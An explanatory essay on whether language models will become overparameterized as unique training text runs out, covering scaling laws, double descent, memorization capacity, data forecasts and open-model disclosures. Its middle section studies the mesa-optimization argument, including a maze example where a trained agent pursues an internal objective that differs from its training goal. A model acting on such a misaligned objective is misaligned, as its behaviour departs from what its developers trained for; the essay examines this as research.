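# Data exhaustion, repeated training text and the return of overparameterized language models

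## What would it mean for language models to become overparameterized again?

A neural network is overparameterized when it has more adjustable numbers than it needs to reproduce every example in its training set exactly, and underparameterized when it has too few. The image classifiers of the 2010s were usually overparameterized. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have mostly been underparameterized. Their developers trained them on far more text than they could store, and went over most of it only once. A long list of stored answers would not fit in such a model, which is one reason to expect it to learn short general procedures instead.

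New text now accumulates much more slowly than computing power. Developers respond by repeating text, building larger models and generating artificial text with existing models. The claim at issue is that language models will therefore become overparameterized again, and that their spare capacity will lead them to store more answers and learn fewer general procedures.

### Parameters, tokens and loss

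The adjustable numbers in a model are called its parameters, and N in the formulas below is the number of parameters. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that did come next. The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so the loss is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred.

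The training loss is the model's average loss over the training text. Developers also keep some text out of training, and the average loss over that text, called the held-out loss, measures how well the model predicts text it wasn't trained on. The model is overfitting when the held-out loss rises while the training loss keeps falling.

An epoch is one full pass over the training set. The number of unique tokens (U) counts each piece of text once, while the number of processed tokens (D) includes repeats. Training for four epochs on 10 billion unique tokens therefore processes 40 billion tokens.

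### The Chinchilla law

Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget a model twice as large can process only half as many tokens. To find the best trade, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters. They fitted the final loss with a formula that researchers now call the Chinchilla law, after the model that came out of the project:

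L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since text is never fully predictable from what came before. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The exponents α and β set how fast these extra losses shrink as N and D grow.

The constants in the original paper were slightly off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered most of the data points from a published chart and found that the fitting program had stopped too early. The published constants implied a compute-optimal ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, which disagreed with the original paper's other two methods. The refit gives E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37, and a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with those methods.

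Two models with nearly the same training budget illustrate the law. The earlier DeepMind model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and processed 300 billion tokens. With the corrected constants, its limited text adds 0.13 to the loss and its limited size adds 0.05. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and processed 1.4 trillion tokens, and each limit adds about 0.08, for a lower total. Chinchilla did beat Gopher on nearly every test that Hoffmann and colleagues ran.

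According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the ratio minimizes loss only for a fixed training budget and leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. Developers who want a model that is cheap to run make it smaller and train it for longer. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of up to 2,000 tokens per parameter for such models.

The law also holds only for fresh text. Every run behind the fit used less than one epoch of data, and Hoffmann and colleagues left repeated passes to future work. (The final Chinchilla model did go over Wikipedia 3.4 times, but Wikipedia made up one percent of its training mixture.) The formula measures text only by D, so it gives the same result for 40 billion fresh tokens as for four passes over 10 billion. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues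 (2026) identify this as the reason the law gives poor guidance once text is scarce.

### When networks could fit everything

Before large language models, researchers mostly worked with a fixed, fairly small dataset and more than enough computing power to fit it. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the correct labels on 50,000 small images with random ones, which left no general pattern to learn. A network with 1.65 million parameters, about 33 per image, still reached 100 percent accuracy on the training images, but it did no better than chance on new ones. With the correct labels, the same network also reached 100 percent on the training images, and it classified about 86 percent of new images correctly even though it had enough parameters to memorize the whole training set.

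Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, found that as a model grows, its error on new data falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern they named double descent. Textbook statistics had suggested only the first two stages, a fall as the model captures more of the real pattern and a rise as it begins to fit noise. The error peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can just fit every training example, and then often falls below its earlier minimum. In one of their experiments, on 10,000 handwritten digits, the error peaked at 10,000 adjustable features, where the model had no predictive ability.

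Their explanation is that a model just large enough to pass through all the data points can do so in very few ways, most of them jagged. A larger model can do so in many ways, and common training methods tend to pick a smooth one. When they fitted ten points with 40 features and then with 4,000, the larger model gave the smoother curve. This explanation is only partial, and Cheng and Spiegel (2026) write in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* that the general cause is still not well understood. In their experiments, the peak nearly vanished when they averaged the predictions of many sampled networks instead of relying on a single best fit, which suggests that this reliance also contributes to the peak.

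### Why single-epoch training was a departure

Early language models followed this older practice. In *One Epoch Is All You Need*, Komatsuzaki (2019) listed 100 epochs for the first GPT and 40 for Google's BERT, and wrote that models commonly had about as many parameters as their datasets had tokens. He proposed collecting more text and using each piece once. In his experiments, a single pass over fresh text reached the same loss 1.9 to 3.3 times faster than ten passes over a smaller set, without overfitting.

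When a model trains on its data only once, the training loss measures its prediction of each passage before it has trained on that passage. Memorizing the exact wording afterwards lowers the loss only if the passage appears again. If no passage repeats, only learning that carries over to other text lowers the loss, and the training loss is as good a measure of the model as the held-out loss.

With trillions of tokens available, this became the normal way to train. Xiao (2024), in *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning*, calls the result heavy underparameterization. He found that training loss and held-out loss stayed close throughout training, even as he scaled model size 500-fold and compute 250,000-fold. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models.

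### Two yardsticks

"Too many parameters for the text" can mean two different things, and they are far apart.

By one measure, a model is overparameterized if it has fewer than 20 unique training tokens per parameter, which makes it larger than the compute-optimal size under the Chinchilla law for one pass over its text. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) count excess parameters this way in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. A model can have such an excess and still be much too small to store its text. The excess means only that the developer could have used the same computing power better if more text had been available.

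The other measure is the storage threshold, the point at which a model's capacity in bits equals the information in its unique training text that cannot be predicted from general knowledge of the language. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimate that small GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. The unpredictable information in the text is roughly 2.6 bits per token, based on the constant E, which is 1.82 in natural-logarithm units.

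A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 10 billion unique tokens has 10 tokens per parameter, so it is twice the compute-optimal size. It can store 3.6 billion bits, about a seventh of the unpredictable part of its text, which comes to about 26 billion bits. The model would need about 7.3 billion parameters to reach the storage threshold on the same text.

On these figures the storage threshold lies at about 1.4 unique tokens per parameter, so a model has to be some 15 times larger than compute-optimal before it could store everything. The same arithmetic for other models, with all their tokens treated as unique, gives:

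| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Size relative to compute-optimal | Capacity relative to unpredictable information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (Meta) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 0.01 times | 0.07% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1 times | 7% |
| The example above | 1 billion | 10 billion | 10 | 2 times | 14% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 19 times | 130% |
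| Largest model of Kim and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 200 million | 0.14 | 140 times | 960% |

The last column could easily be off by a factor of two. E describes an ideal predictor, and a real model's general knowledge leaves more of the text unexplained, so the true percentages are lower. Gopher is therefore best described as near the threshold. The 1.4-billion-parameter model is well past it on any reasonable assumption, but it was an experiment built to simulate a future shortage of text.

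The storage threshold plays much the same role for language models as the interpolation threshold did for image classifiers. Morris and colleagues trained small models to saturation on datasets of different sizes, and double descent appeared at the point where the information in the data began to exceed the model's capacity. They suggest that a model generalizes because it can no longer store each example separately and has to share information between examples.

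### The claim as a chain

The worry about overparameterization consists of five claims. Each depends on the one before it, but could be false even if the earlier ones are true.

1. Unique text per parameter falls. Kim and colleagues give growth rates of 3 percent a year for web text and fourfold a year for the compute that goes into training on it. But the ratio falls only if developers spend a good part of that compute on parameters. They could spend it on more epochs, or keep their models small because small models are cheaper to run.

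2. The model gains room to store cases. Here the distance between the two yardsticks matters. A drop from 2,000 unique tokens per parameter to 100 would be a very large change in practice, and the model could still store only a little over one percent of the unpredictable information in its text.

3. Repeated passes make the model use that room. Gopher had room for a large part of its text but little occasion to store it, because it drew 300 billion tokens from a collection that later supplied Chinchilla with 1.4 trillion, mostly without repeats. Few parameters per token and few epochs are separate protections, and losing one does not mean losing the other. Developers can also penalize large parameter values during training, which makes it harder for a model to fit the peculiarities of repeated text.

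4. Training rewards compact procedures less. This is the step that the older research puts most in doubt. The image classifiers of Zhang and colleagues could have memorized every label, and they still learned something general. Belkin and colleagues argue that larger models can find simpler fits, and according to *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) larger models in the second descent can even be more compressible than smaller ones. Whether this carries over to language is unsettled: *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the theory, lists as open problems both training over many epochs and the question of whether language models can fit their data completely without harm.

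5. Search policies become less favored. A search policy is a learned solution that generates options and picks one by an internal criterion, and researchers call a model that works this way a mesa-optimizer. The alternative is a lookup policy, which stores an answer or a narrow rule for each kind of case. The argument that a shortage of parameters favors search rests on search being the shorter of the two to write down. Plenty of short procedures involve no search, though. The rule for adding two numbers is compact and never compares options, so a model could lose some of its general rules without becoming any less likely to search. Search could also survive with plenty of room for lookup, if it gives better predictions on problems that the stored cases do not cover.

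## Why would a shortage of parameters favor search over stored answers?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes the main argument that training can produce search policies. It calls a system an optimizer if the system searches possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Because this definition concerns the internal process, good results alone don't show that a system is an optimizer. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the person who designed the cap did the searching.

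Training is an optimizer in this sense, because it searches for parameter values that give a low loss. If it produces a mesa-optimizer, that model's objective may differ from the training objective. In one of the paper's examples, an agent is trained to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to reach anything red instead, and its behavior in training would look the same. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it would navigate skillfully to a red object instead of a door.

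### Search as compression

Hubinger and colleagues describe a mesa-optimizer as a highly compressed version of the behavior it produces, because its parameters need to hold only a search method and an objective. Chess has an enormous number of possible positions, but a program can play well from all of them with one strategy, a tree search guided by rules of thumb.

They argue that training on even a single maze could be enough for a model to learn to search. If the maze is long, a list of every turn takes more bits than a general method for finding paths. A training process with a strong enough bias toward short descriptions might therefore produce a model that can solve any maze.

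The argument doesn't apply to every task. Simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so search can't improve on them, and random labels have no pattern to compress.

### Why varied tasks favor search

Hubinger and colleagues also give a toy model of how much work training should leave to the model's own search. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Training has P bits to spend on an environment with N kinds of situation, each of which needs completely different behavior. Producing a model that can do x bits of search costs f(x) of them. The other P − f(x) bits go into tuning the model's responses directly, and the N situations have to share them. Each situation therefore gets

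(P − f(x))/N + x

bits of optimization. The x isn't divided by N because the model can apply its whole search to whatever situation it is in.

The paper does not specify f. As an illustration, if P is 1,000 and f(x) is x², the best choice with 10 situations is x = 5, and each situation gets 102.5 bits, barely more than the 100 it would get without search. With 50 situations, the best choice is x = 25, and each gets 32.5 bits, 77 percent of them from search, compared with 20 without search.

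P grows roughly with the number of training steps, so more training on the same situations raises P without changing N. If P rises to 4,000 with 50 situations, the best x is still 25, but the total per situation is now 92.5 bits and the share from search falls to 27 percent. Search is still worth having, but direct tuning contributes a larger share than before. Hubinger and colleagues warn that the model makes "many questionable simplifying assumptions".

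### When a procedure is shorter than a table

The description length of something is the number of bits it takes to write it down. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) sets out the minimum description length principle, which Rissanen introduced in 1978. The principle selects the model that minimizes the number of bits needed to describe the model plus the number needed to describe the data given the model. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) notes that at most 2^n predictors can have descriptions of n bits or fewer. Because there are so few short rules, one that fits a lot of data is unlikely to fit it by luck.

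Suppose a task has k distinct cases. A table that spends b bits on each case costs kb bits, while a general procedure costs a fixed c bits however many cases there are. If both give the right answers, the procedure is shorter once

k > c/b

As an illustration, let the procedure cost 1,000,000 bits and each table entry 20 bits. The two are then equally long at 50,000 cases.

| Distinct cases | Passes over them | Cases processed | Length of table | Length of procedure |
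|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 200,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 200,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits |
| 50,000 | 1 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 20,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits |

Two of these rows have the same amount of training, a million processed cases. The table of stored answers is a fifth as long as the procedure when 10,000 cases are repeated 100 times, but 20 times as long when all million cases are different. Repetition adds training but no new entries, so it doesn't make the table longer.

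### Where the number of parameters comes in

Model size limits how much a model can hold, so it matters even though it doesn't appear in the break-even formula. Hubinger and colleagues argue that training pushes a model toward compressed solutions because it optimizes for the best performance possible at a given size.

With 100,000 distinct cases, the table in the example takes 2 million bits. A model with room for less than 1 million bits can hold neither the full table nor the procedure, so it must use something cruder. With room for between 1 and 2 million bits, it can hold only the procedure. With room for more than 2 million, it can hold either, and something other than capacity determines which one it learns. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues estimated, models with about 280,000 to 560,000 parameters can hold only the procedure.

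Hubinger and colleagues also expect larger models to be more likely to contain a mesa-optimizer, because they can represent a wider range of algorithms. A shortage of parameters therefore favors search only in a model that is big enough to implement it.

A language model also learns many tasks at once, and they all share the same capacity. A model far too small to store its whole training text can still store a table of answers for a few thousand common cases, but the bits it uses for that table are unavailable for anything else. This tradeoff should shrink toward zero as the model approaches the storage threshold.

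### The cost of computing an answer

Search has a shorter description than a lookup table of stored answers but takes more computation for each answer. Hubinger, interviewed in 2021 on the podcast AXRP, compared the choice to memoization, a programming technique that stores a function's results to avoid recomputing them. A preference for fast models would favor the table. The 2019 paper already contained this qualification, along with a conjecture that the smallest Boolean circuit (a network of logic gates) that solves a problem can never be a mesa-optimizer.

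Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, argues that limits on computation largely defeat the compression argument. If running time doesn't matter, the shortest program that solves a problem is usually some kind of search. But gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the parameters of a network that does a fixed amount of arithmetic per answer. In Vendrov's example, the network performs at most 50 steps in sequence, with 100 million multiplications and additions in each. Arithmetic used to compare candidates is then unavailable for computing a better answer directly.

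He makes an exception for tasks with few shortcuts, such as randomly generated mazes, where search may add little overhead and a bias toward simplicity could be decisive. He also notes John Wentworth's reply that some general-purpose rules of thumb make search much more efficient than trying every option. A model could combine the two approaches by using learned heuristics to narrow the options, then searching briefly among the few that remain.

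At least one well-studied network has learned to plan. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) examined a network trained on a puzzle game in which some moves cannot be undone. They found an internal plan that predicts the network's moves about 50 steps ahead and affects what it does. The network sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute. They show that training rewards this behavior.

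*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) traces how the same network extends plans forward and backtracks, and presents the network as a model organism of mesa-optimization. The network's internal scores differ slightly from its training reward because they ignore the length of a plan, while the reward subtracts 0.1 for every step. The two papers are good evidence that training can produce search in a puzzle with few shortcuts, but neither shows that a shortage of parameters caused the search.

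### Networks that cannot loop

A search program is short because it repeats the same steps. The Sokoban network is recurrent, meaning it applies the same parameters at every time step, so it can repeat a search step without storing it twice. Most language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers, each normally with its own parameters.

A reader of Hubinger's blog post *Inductive biases stick around* (2019) objected that search is hardly compressible in a network that can't loop. Each round that depends on the previous round's result needs its own parameters, and gradient descent has to learn the same operation separately in each place. Suppose the million-bit procedure in the example is a single operation that the model must perform 20 times in sequence. The network then has to store 20 copies, which take 20 million bits, and the break-even point rises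 from 50,000 distinct cases to a million.

Language models can get around this by writing down an intermediate result and continuing from it, using the same parameters for every new token. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, cites proofs that writing intermediate steps lets a transformer, in principle, carry out any computation. Some newer transformers also apply the same layers repeatedly. The objection is therefore strong against search within the computation of a single token but much weaker against search spread over a long chain of reasoning.

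### Whether training rewards short descriptions

Gradient descent never measures description length. Developers commonly add weight decay, which shrinks the parameters a little at every update, but it isn't obvious that small parameters mean a short description. Another reader of Hubinger's post argued that people use "simple" to mean both smooth and short to describe, and that something can often have one property without the other. A tall square wave has a short description but isn't smooth. Storing each parameter with fewer digits shortens a network's description without making its output smoother.

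Musat proves that in a looped transformer that stores its parameters at fixed precision, the smallest total parameter size that can compute a given function is closely tied to K, the length in bits of the shortest program for that function. As K grows, this size approaches K/log₂K, up to a constant factor. Roughly, the logarithm appears because describing such a network means listing where its nonzero parameters are, and each location takes a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the number of nonzero parameters. A small total parameter size therefore implies a short program. But the theorem concerns the best possible network and doesn't show whether gradient descent would find it.

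For networks that don't loop, Musat cites a result by Jacot (2025) that ties total parameter size in residual networks, a common design with a fixed number of layers, to the size of the smallest binary circuit that approximates the same function. This seems important to the case for search because a circuit needs separate gates for every step, so a penalty on circuit size is partly a penalty on computation. If the conjecture about minimal circuits is right, the ideal result of such a penalty would not be a mesa-optimizer.

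Gradient descent also has to reach a solution through small improvements. Hubinger and colleagues noted that a large part of a search algorithm might have to be in place before any of it helps, so training could miss it even if the finished algorithm would do very well. They wrote that it was unclear how strongly realistic training methods would select for mesa-optimizers. In the 2021 interview, Hubinger said he did not know whether search is simple by the measures that apply to actual networks, though he guessed that it is not very hard to encode.

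### Compact rules that involve no search

Other compact procedures besides addition also work without search. Gauss–Jordan elimination solves systems of linear equations directly. A thermostat compares the current temperature with a target and switches the heating on or off. In the interview on AXRP, Hubinger guessed that OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level, relied mainly on heuristics even though its overall behavior looked directed at winning.

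Heuristics can also take few bits to store. If a 30-bit rule can replace 20 entries in the earlier table, storage falls from 20 bits per case to 1.5, and the million-bit search procedure becomes shorter only beyond about 667,000 cases. Between 50,000 and 667,000 cases, search is shorter than a table of answers but longer than a list of rules.

Heuristics work best on the kinds of cases that produced them. A search can work out a response to a new situation, provided the model can predict the results of its options well. The argument that a shortage of parameters favors search therefore depends at least as much on the variety of the training tasks as on the bits that search saves.

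### Why a bias toward simplicity might survive in larger models

In *Inductive biases stick around*, Hubinger argues that compression should still matter when models become very large. He starts from double descent, in which larger models do better on new data even past the interpolation threshold, where they can't fit their training data any better. He attributes the improvement to which of the many possible fits training selects. If training roughly favors simple fits, then larger models compute simpler functions, even though they have more parameters.

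He concedes that a larger model's full list of parameters would probably take longer to describe, because much of it is noise. His claim is about what he calls "essential complexity", which excludes the noise. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) offers one way to measure the information in a network without counting its parameters. It adds up the network's loss on each example just before training on that example, then subtracts the trained network's loss on the same examples. The difference is the extra loss from having had to learn. The paper proves that, apart from a correction term, this difference is an upper bound on the description length of the trained parameters relative to what the training method tends to produce. A very large network can therefore have a short description in this sense.

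Hubinger limits this reply to models with zero training error, and most language models are well short of that. Before that point, he says, a larger model can certainly be more complex. He also expects the bias toward simplicity to matter least at the interpolation threshold. If he is right, models that grow faster than their supply of text would pass through the region where the bias is least helpful before reaching the one where his argument applies.

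*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) found that the estimated penalty on complexity fell as small transformers became wider, which is some evidence that the bias weakens.

### A limit on capacity and a bias in training

Data exhaustion affects these two sources of compression differently. A hard limit on capacity excludes every solution that doesn't fit, however well it would predict. Adding parameters raises the limit, so a 2-million-bit table that can't fit in a small model can fit in a larger one. If developers keep adding parameters while unique text grows slowly, the limit will eventually stop ruling out lookup policies. By the earlier estimate, a lookup table for the whole text would fit once the ratio falls to about 1.4 unique tokens per parameter, although tables for particular tasks would fit sooner.

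A bias in the training process favors some of the solutions that fit over others. If it favors short descriptions, it favors the procedure whenever k is greater than c/b, regardless of the number of parameters. A shortage of new text stops k from growing but doesn't reduce it. This version of the argument therefore still holds when new text runs out, as long as training has such a bias and the bias doesn't weaken as models get larger.

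Repetition can still outweigh the bias when the table predicts the training data better than the procedure does. Suppose there are again 100,000 distinct cases, and the procedure leaves half a bit of avoidable loss on each while the table leaves none. The table takes an extra million bits to describe but reduces the loss by 50,000 bits per pass. A learner that counts every repeat as new evidence would switch to the table after 20 passes, even though the procedure is still half as long. If the learner weighted description length twice as heavily, it would switch after 40 passes.

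## Is unique text running out, and how much is left per parameter?

The number of distinct cases in a model's training data, and how often each is repeated, depend on how much usable text exists. The best-known estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) put the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expect the largest training runs to use all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032.

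Unique text has run out when the training set for a single model is as large as the stock of available text, so the developer of a larger model has no new text to add. Later models can still train on the same text, because training doesn't destroy it.

### How the estimate works

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Google's index contains 250 billion web pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token is about 4 bytes, so the index holds roughly 440 trillion tokens. Their simulations, which allow for the uncertainty in each of these numbers, give 510 trillion, with a 95 percent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Most of that spread comes from the number of pages, which could be between 100 billion and 1.2 trillion.

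Villalobos and colleagues then adjust their estimate for quality and repetition. Much web text is too poor to help a model, and they conclude from published filtering experiments that developers can use 10 to 40 percent of what remains after removing duplicates. They multiply the result by 3 to 5 because developers can train on the same text more than once. Experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues suggested that repetition could increase a dataset's effective size by a factor of 3 to 15, but the upper end would take a very large number of inefficient epochs, so Villalobos and colleagues cap the factor at 5.

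Keeping 20 percent of 510 trillion tokens leaves about 100 trillion, and a factor of 4 for repetition raises that to 400 trillion, close to the headline figure of 300 trillion. The headline figure therefore already includes repetition, so multiplying it by a number of epochs would count repetition twice. The relevant number for unique tokens per parameter is the 100 trillion, though it could be 50 or 200 trillion depending on how strict the filter is.

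Some of this text is hard to get. Common Crawl, the public archive behind most open training sets, holds about 130 trillion tokens before filtering, so the same filter would leave 13 to 52 trillion. Text is also much scarcer in some languages than in others. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that Chinese makes up 1.3 percent of web content. If the same percentage holds for usable tokens, only about 1.3 trillion of the 100 trillion are Chinese. Stan also reports that Beijing has a 2028 plan to build national AI datasets.

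### When one training run would need all of it

On the demand side, Villalobos and colleagues looked at about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024. The models' training sets grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, and the largest in 2024 typically had around 10 trillion tokens. At that rate, the largest training sets would grow from 10 trillion to 300 trillion tokens in a little under four years.

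Their second projection starts from computing power. If C is the number of operations in a training run, and developers keep to 20 tokens per parameter, then C = 6ND and D = 20N together give

D = √(20C/6)

Weighting the two projections equally gives 2028 as the median year for full use of the available text. A training run that year would take about 5 × 10^28 operations.

Developers would run out of unique text sooner if they overtrained their models by using more than the compute-optimal 20 tokens per parameter. At five times that ratio, they would use up the stock in 2027. At 100 times, which could sometimes be the most profitable choice according to a model of revenues and costs, they would use it up in 2025.

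This means the faster developers use up the text, the smaller their models are relative to the text they use, so there is less reason to worry about overparameterization. The table applies the forecast to models that use all their parameters for every token. It assumes 100 trillion unique tokens in each case and uses the storage estimates from earlier.

| Tokens per parameter, repeats included | Year of full use | Parameters | Unique tokens per parameter | Capacity relative to unpredictable information |
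|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2028 | 20 trillion | 5 | 27% |
| 100 | 2027 | 3.2 trillion | 32 | 4% |
| 2,000 | 2025 | 150 billion | 670 | 0.2% |

Even in the first row, the model is still too small to store its text when the text runs out. One more year of fourfold growth in compute, spent entirely on parameters, would lower the ratio from 5 unique tokens per parameter to 1.25, slightly below the storage threshold of about 1.4. In the other two rows, developers would have to change their policy completely, or continue for years, before their models came close to that threshold.

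The forecast has also been wrong before. The 2022 version predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It counted only about 10 trillion tokens as high-quality because it assumed a good training set was a roughly even mix of web pages and curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text could work better than curated collections, which raised the estimate of usable text about fivefold, and the allowance for repetition raised it again. Both increases came from changes in what counted as usable text, while the web itself grew far less.

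### How fast text and compute grow

The growth rates that Kim and colleagues give, 1.03 times a year for web text and 4 times for pretraining compute, come from Epoch. (Pretraining is the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) The rate for text is uncertain. Villalobos and colleagues themselves settled on a range of 0 to 10 percent a year because the evidence was mixed. The average web page gets 2 to 4 percent longer each year, and the number of internet users grows at a similar rate. But Google's index seems to have stayed about the same size for a decade, perhaps because old pages disappear about as fast as new ones appear.

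The exact growth rate of the text stock makes little difference. Training compute quadruples every year, and a compute-optimal run with four times the compute has twice the parameters and twice the tokens, so demand for text doubles every year. After ten years, a stock growing by 20 percent a year would be about 2.5 times the size of one growing by 10 percent, and training sets grow by roughly that much in one year.

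The growth rate for compute matters much more, but it's less clear that it still holds for pretraining. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, while OpenAI's spending grew about threefold a year. But these figures are totals, and a company can quadruple its total spending without needing more web text if the money goes to serving more customers, running more experiments or doing more reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from attempts at tasks.

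### What developers disclose

The leading developers of closed models rarely publish the size of their models or training sets, so most of the evidence comes from open models, whose parameters anyone can download. Most large open models are now mixture-of-experts models, in which many layers contain subnetworks called experts and the model picks a few of them for each token. Motif 3, for example, has 384 experts in each such layer and picks eight, plus one that is always on. A model's total parameters include every expert, and its active parameters are those it uses for any one token.

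The figures below come from NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) and the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* by Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026). The ratios are simple divisions.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Processed tokens | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter | Stated repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
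| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 55 billion | 20 trillion | 36 | 364 | extra weight on PDF text late in training |
| Motif 3 | 314 billion | 13.2 billion | 12.5 trillion | 40 | 947 | unknown |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 43 | 1,308 | unknown |
| Trinity Mini | 26 billion | 3 billion | 10 trillion | 385 | 3,333 | unknown |
| Trinity Nano | 6 billion | 1 billion | 10 trillion | 1,667 | 10,000 | unknown |
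| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

Every model with a known token count was trained on more than the compute-optimal 20 tokens per parameter, even counting total parameters, which gives a lower ratio than counting active ones. If the estimated capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter also holds for mixture-of-experts models, the three large ones could store between 3 and 4 percent of the unpredictable information in their training text, again counting total parameters.

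These are processed tokens, so the number of unique tokens per parameter can only be lower. If NVIDIA had trained on its text four times on average, Nemotron 3 Ultra would have 9 unique tokens per total parameter. That would make it overparameterized by the compute-optimal measure, though it could store only about 15 percent of its text. To reach the storage threshold, NVIDIA would have had to train it for 26 passes over 770 billion unique tokens.

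Among developers who publish their numbers, training sets have grown much more slowly than Villalobos and colleagues projected. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and growth at 2.4 times a year would have led to about 86 trillion in 2026. The largest training set in the table has 20 trillion, about a fifth of the estimated 100 trillion unique tokens, and some of it is text that other models wrote. The slower growth could mean that good text is already hard to find, or only that these developers had too little compute to need more. Training Nemotron 3 Ultra took about 7 × 10^24 operations by the usual formula, far fewer than the largest closed developers can run.

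### Which text developers repeat

Average epoch counts are low. Villalobos and colleagues give 1 to 4 as typical. But developers don't repeat everything equally. They decide what share of the training mixture each source should have, and the number of epochs follows:

epochs = share of the mixture × processed tokens / size of the source

There is enough broad web text to fill a large share of a training mixture without repeats. Repeated text usually comes from encyclopedias, mathematics and other curated collections, because developers want more of it than exists. For example, if a 10-billion-token encyclopedia makes up 0.5% of a 20-trillion-token mixture, the model trains on it ten times. Chinchilla was an early case, with 3.4 passes over Wikipedia.

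Developers also change the mixture of text during training. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on 15 trillion tokens chosen mainly for diversity, then on 5 trillion chosen mainly for quality. The share of web text, including machine-written versions of it, fell from 49 percent in the first phase to 38 percent in the second. NVIDIA also filtered a large collection of text from PDF files and gave it more weight in the second phase.

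The average number of unique tokens per parameter can hide a good deal of repetition. Suppose a model with 550 billion parameters processes 16 trillion web tokens once and half a trillion curated tokens eight times. It processes 20 trillion tokens in total, of which 16.5 trillion are unique. That is 30 unique tokens per parameter, which looks safe from memorization. The model can store about 2 trillion bits. All its text contains 43 trillion bits of unpredictable information, but the part it sees eight times contains only 1.3 trillion. So a model that could never store its whole training set may still have room for everything it sees repeatedly, although storing all of that would take up about two thirds of its capacity.

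This seems to me the weakest point in any reassurance based on averages.

### Filtering and model size

Strict filtering reduces the number of unique tokens and encourages repetition. In one of the experiments behind the 10 to 40 percent range, researchers got the best results by cutting a sample of web text to a tenth of its size. Adding the rest back seemed no better than repeating the best tenth. A filter that strict would leave 13 trillion tokens from all of Common Crawl, fewer than Nemotron 3 Ultra processed.

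Larger models may benefit from looser filters. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of training methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and better methods by a factor of 3.7. They suspect that careful selection helps less as models grow, because a large model has spare capacity and can separate useful text from junk itself. Aggressive filtering would also make a large run repeat its data for dozens of epochs, and they cite evidence that this works worse than using a larger dataset of lower average quality. Their own runs stopped at 10^19 operations, so they didn't measure the effect in large models. If they're right, developers of large models have a reason to accept worse text before heavy repetition, which would give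 them more unique tokens to train on.

For a given amount of training text, a smaller model gets more tokens per parameter. Trinity Nano was trained on as many tokens as Trinity Mini, which has more than four times as many parameters. Patel and Han write that even frontier models can have up to 100 times the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, partly because developers also have to run them during reinforcement learning.

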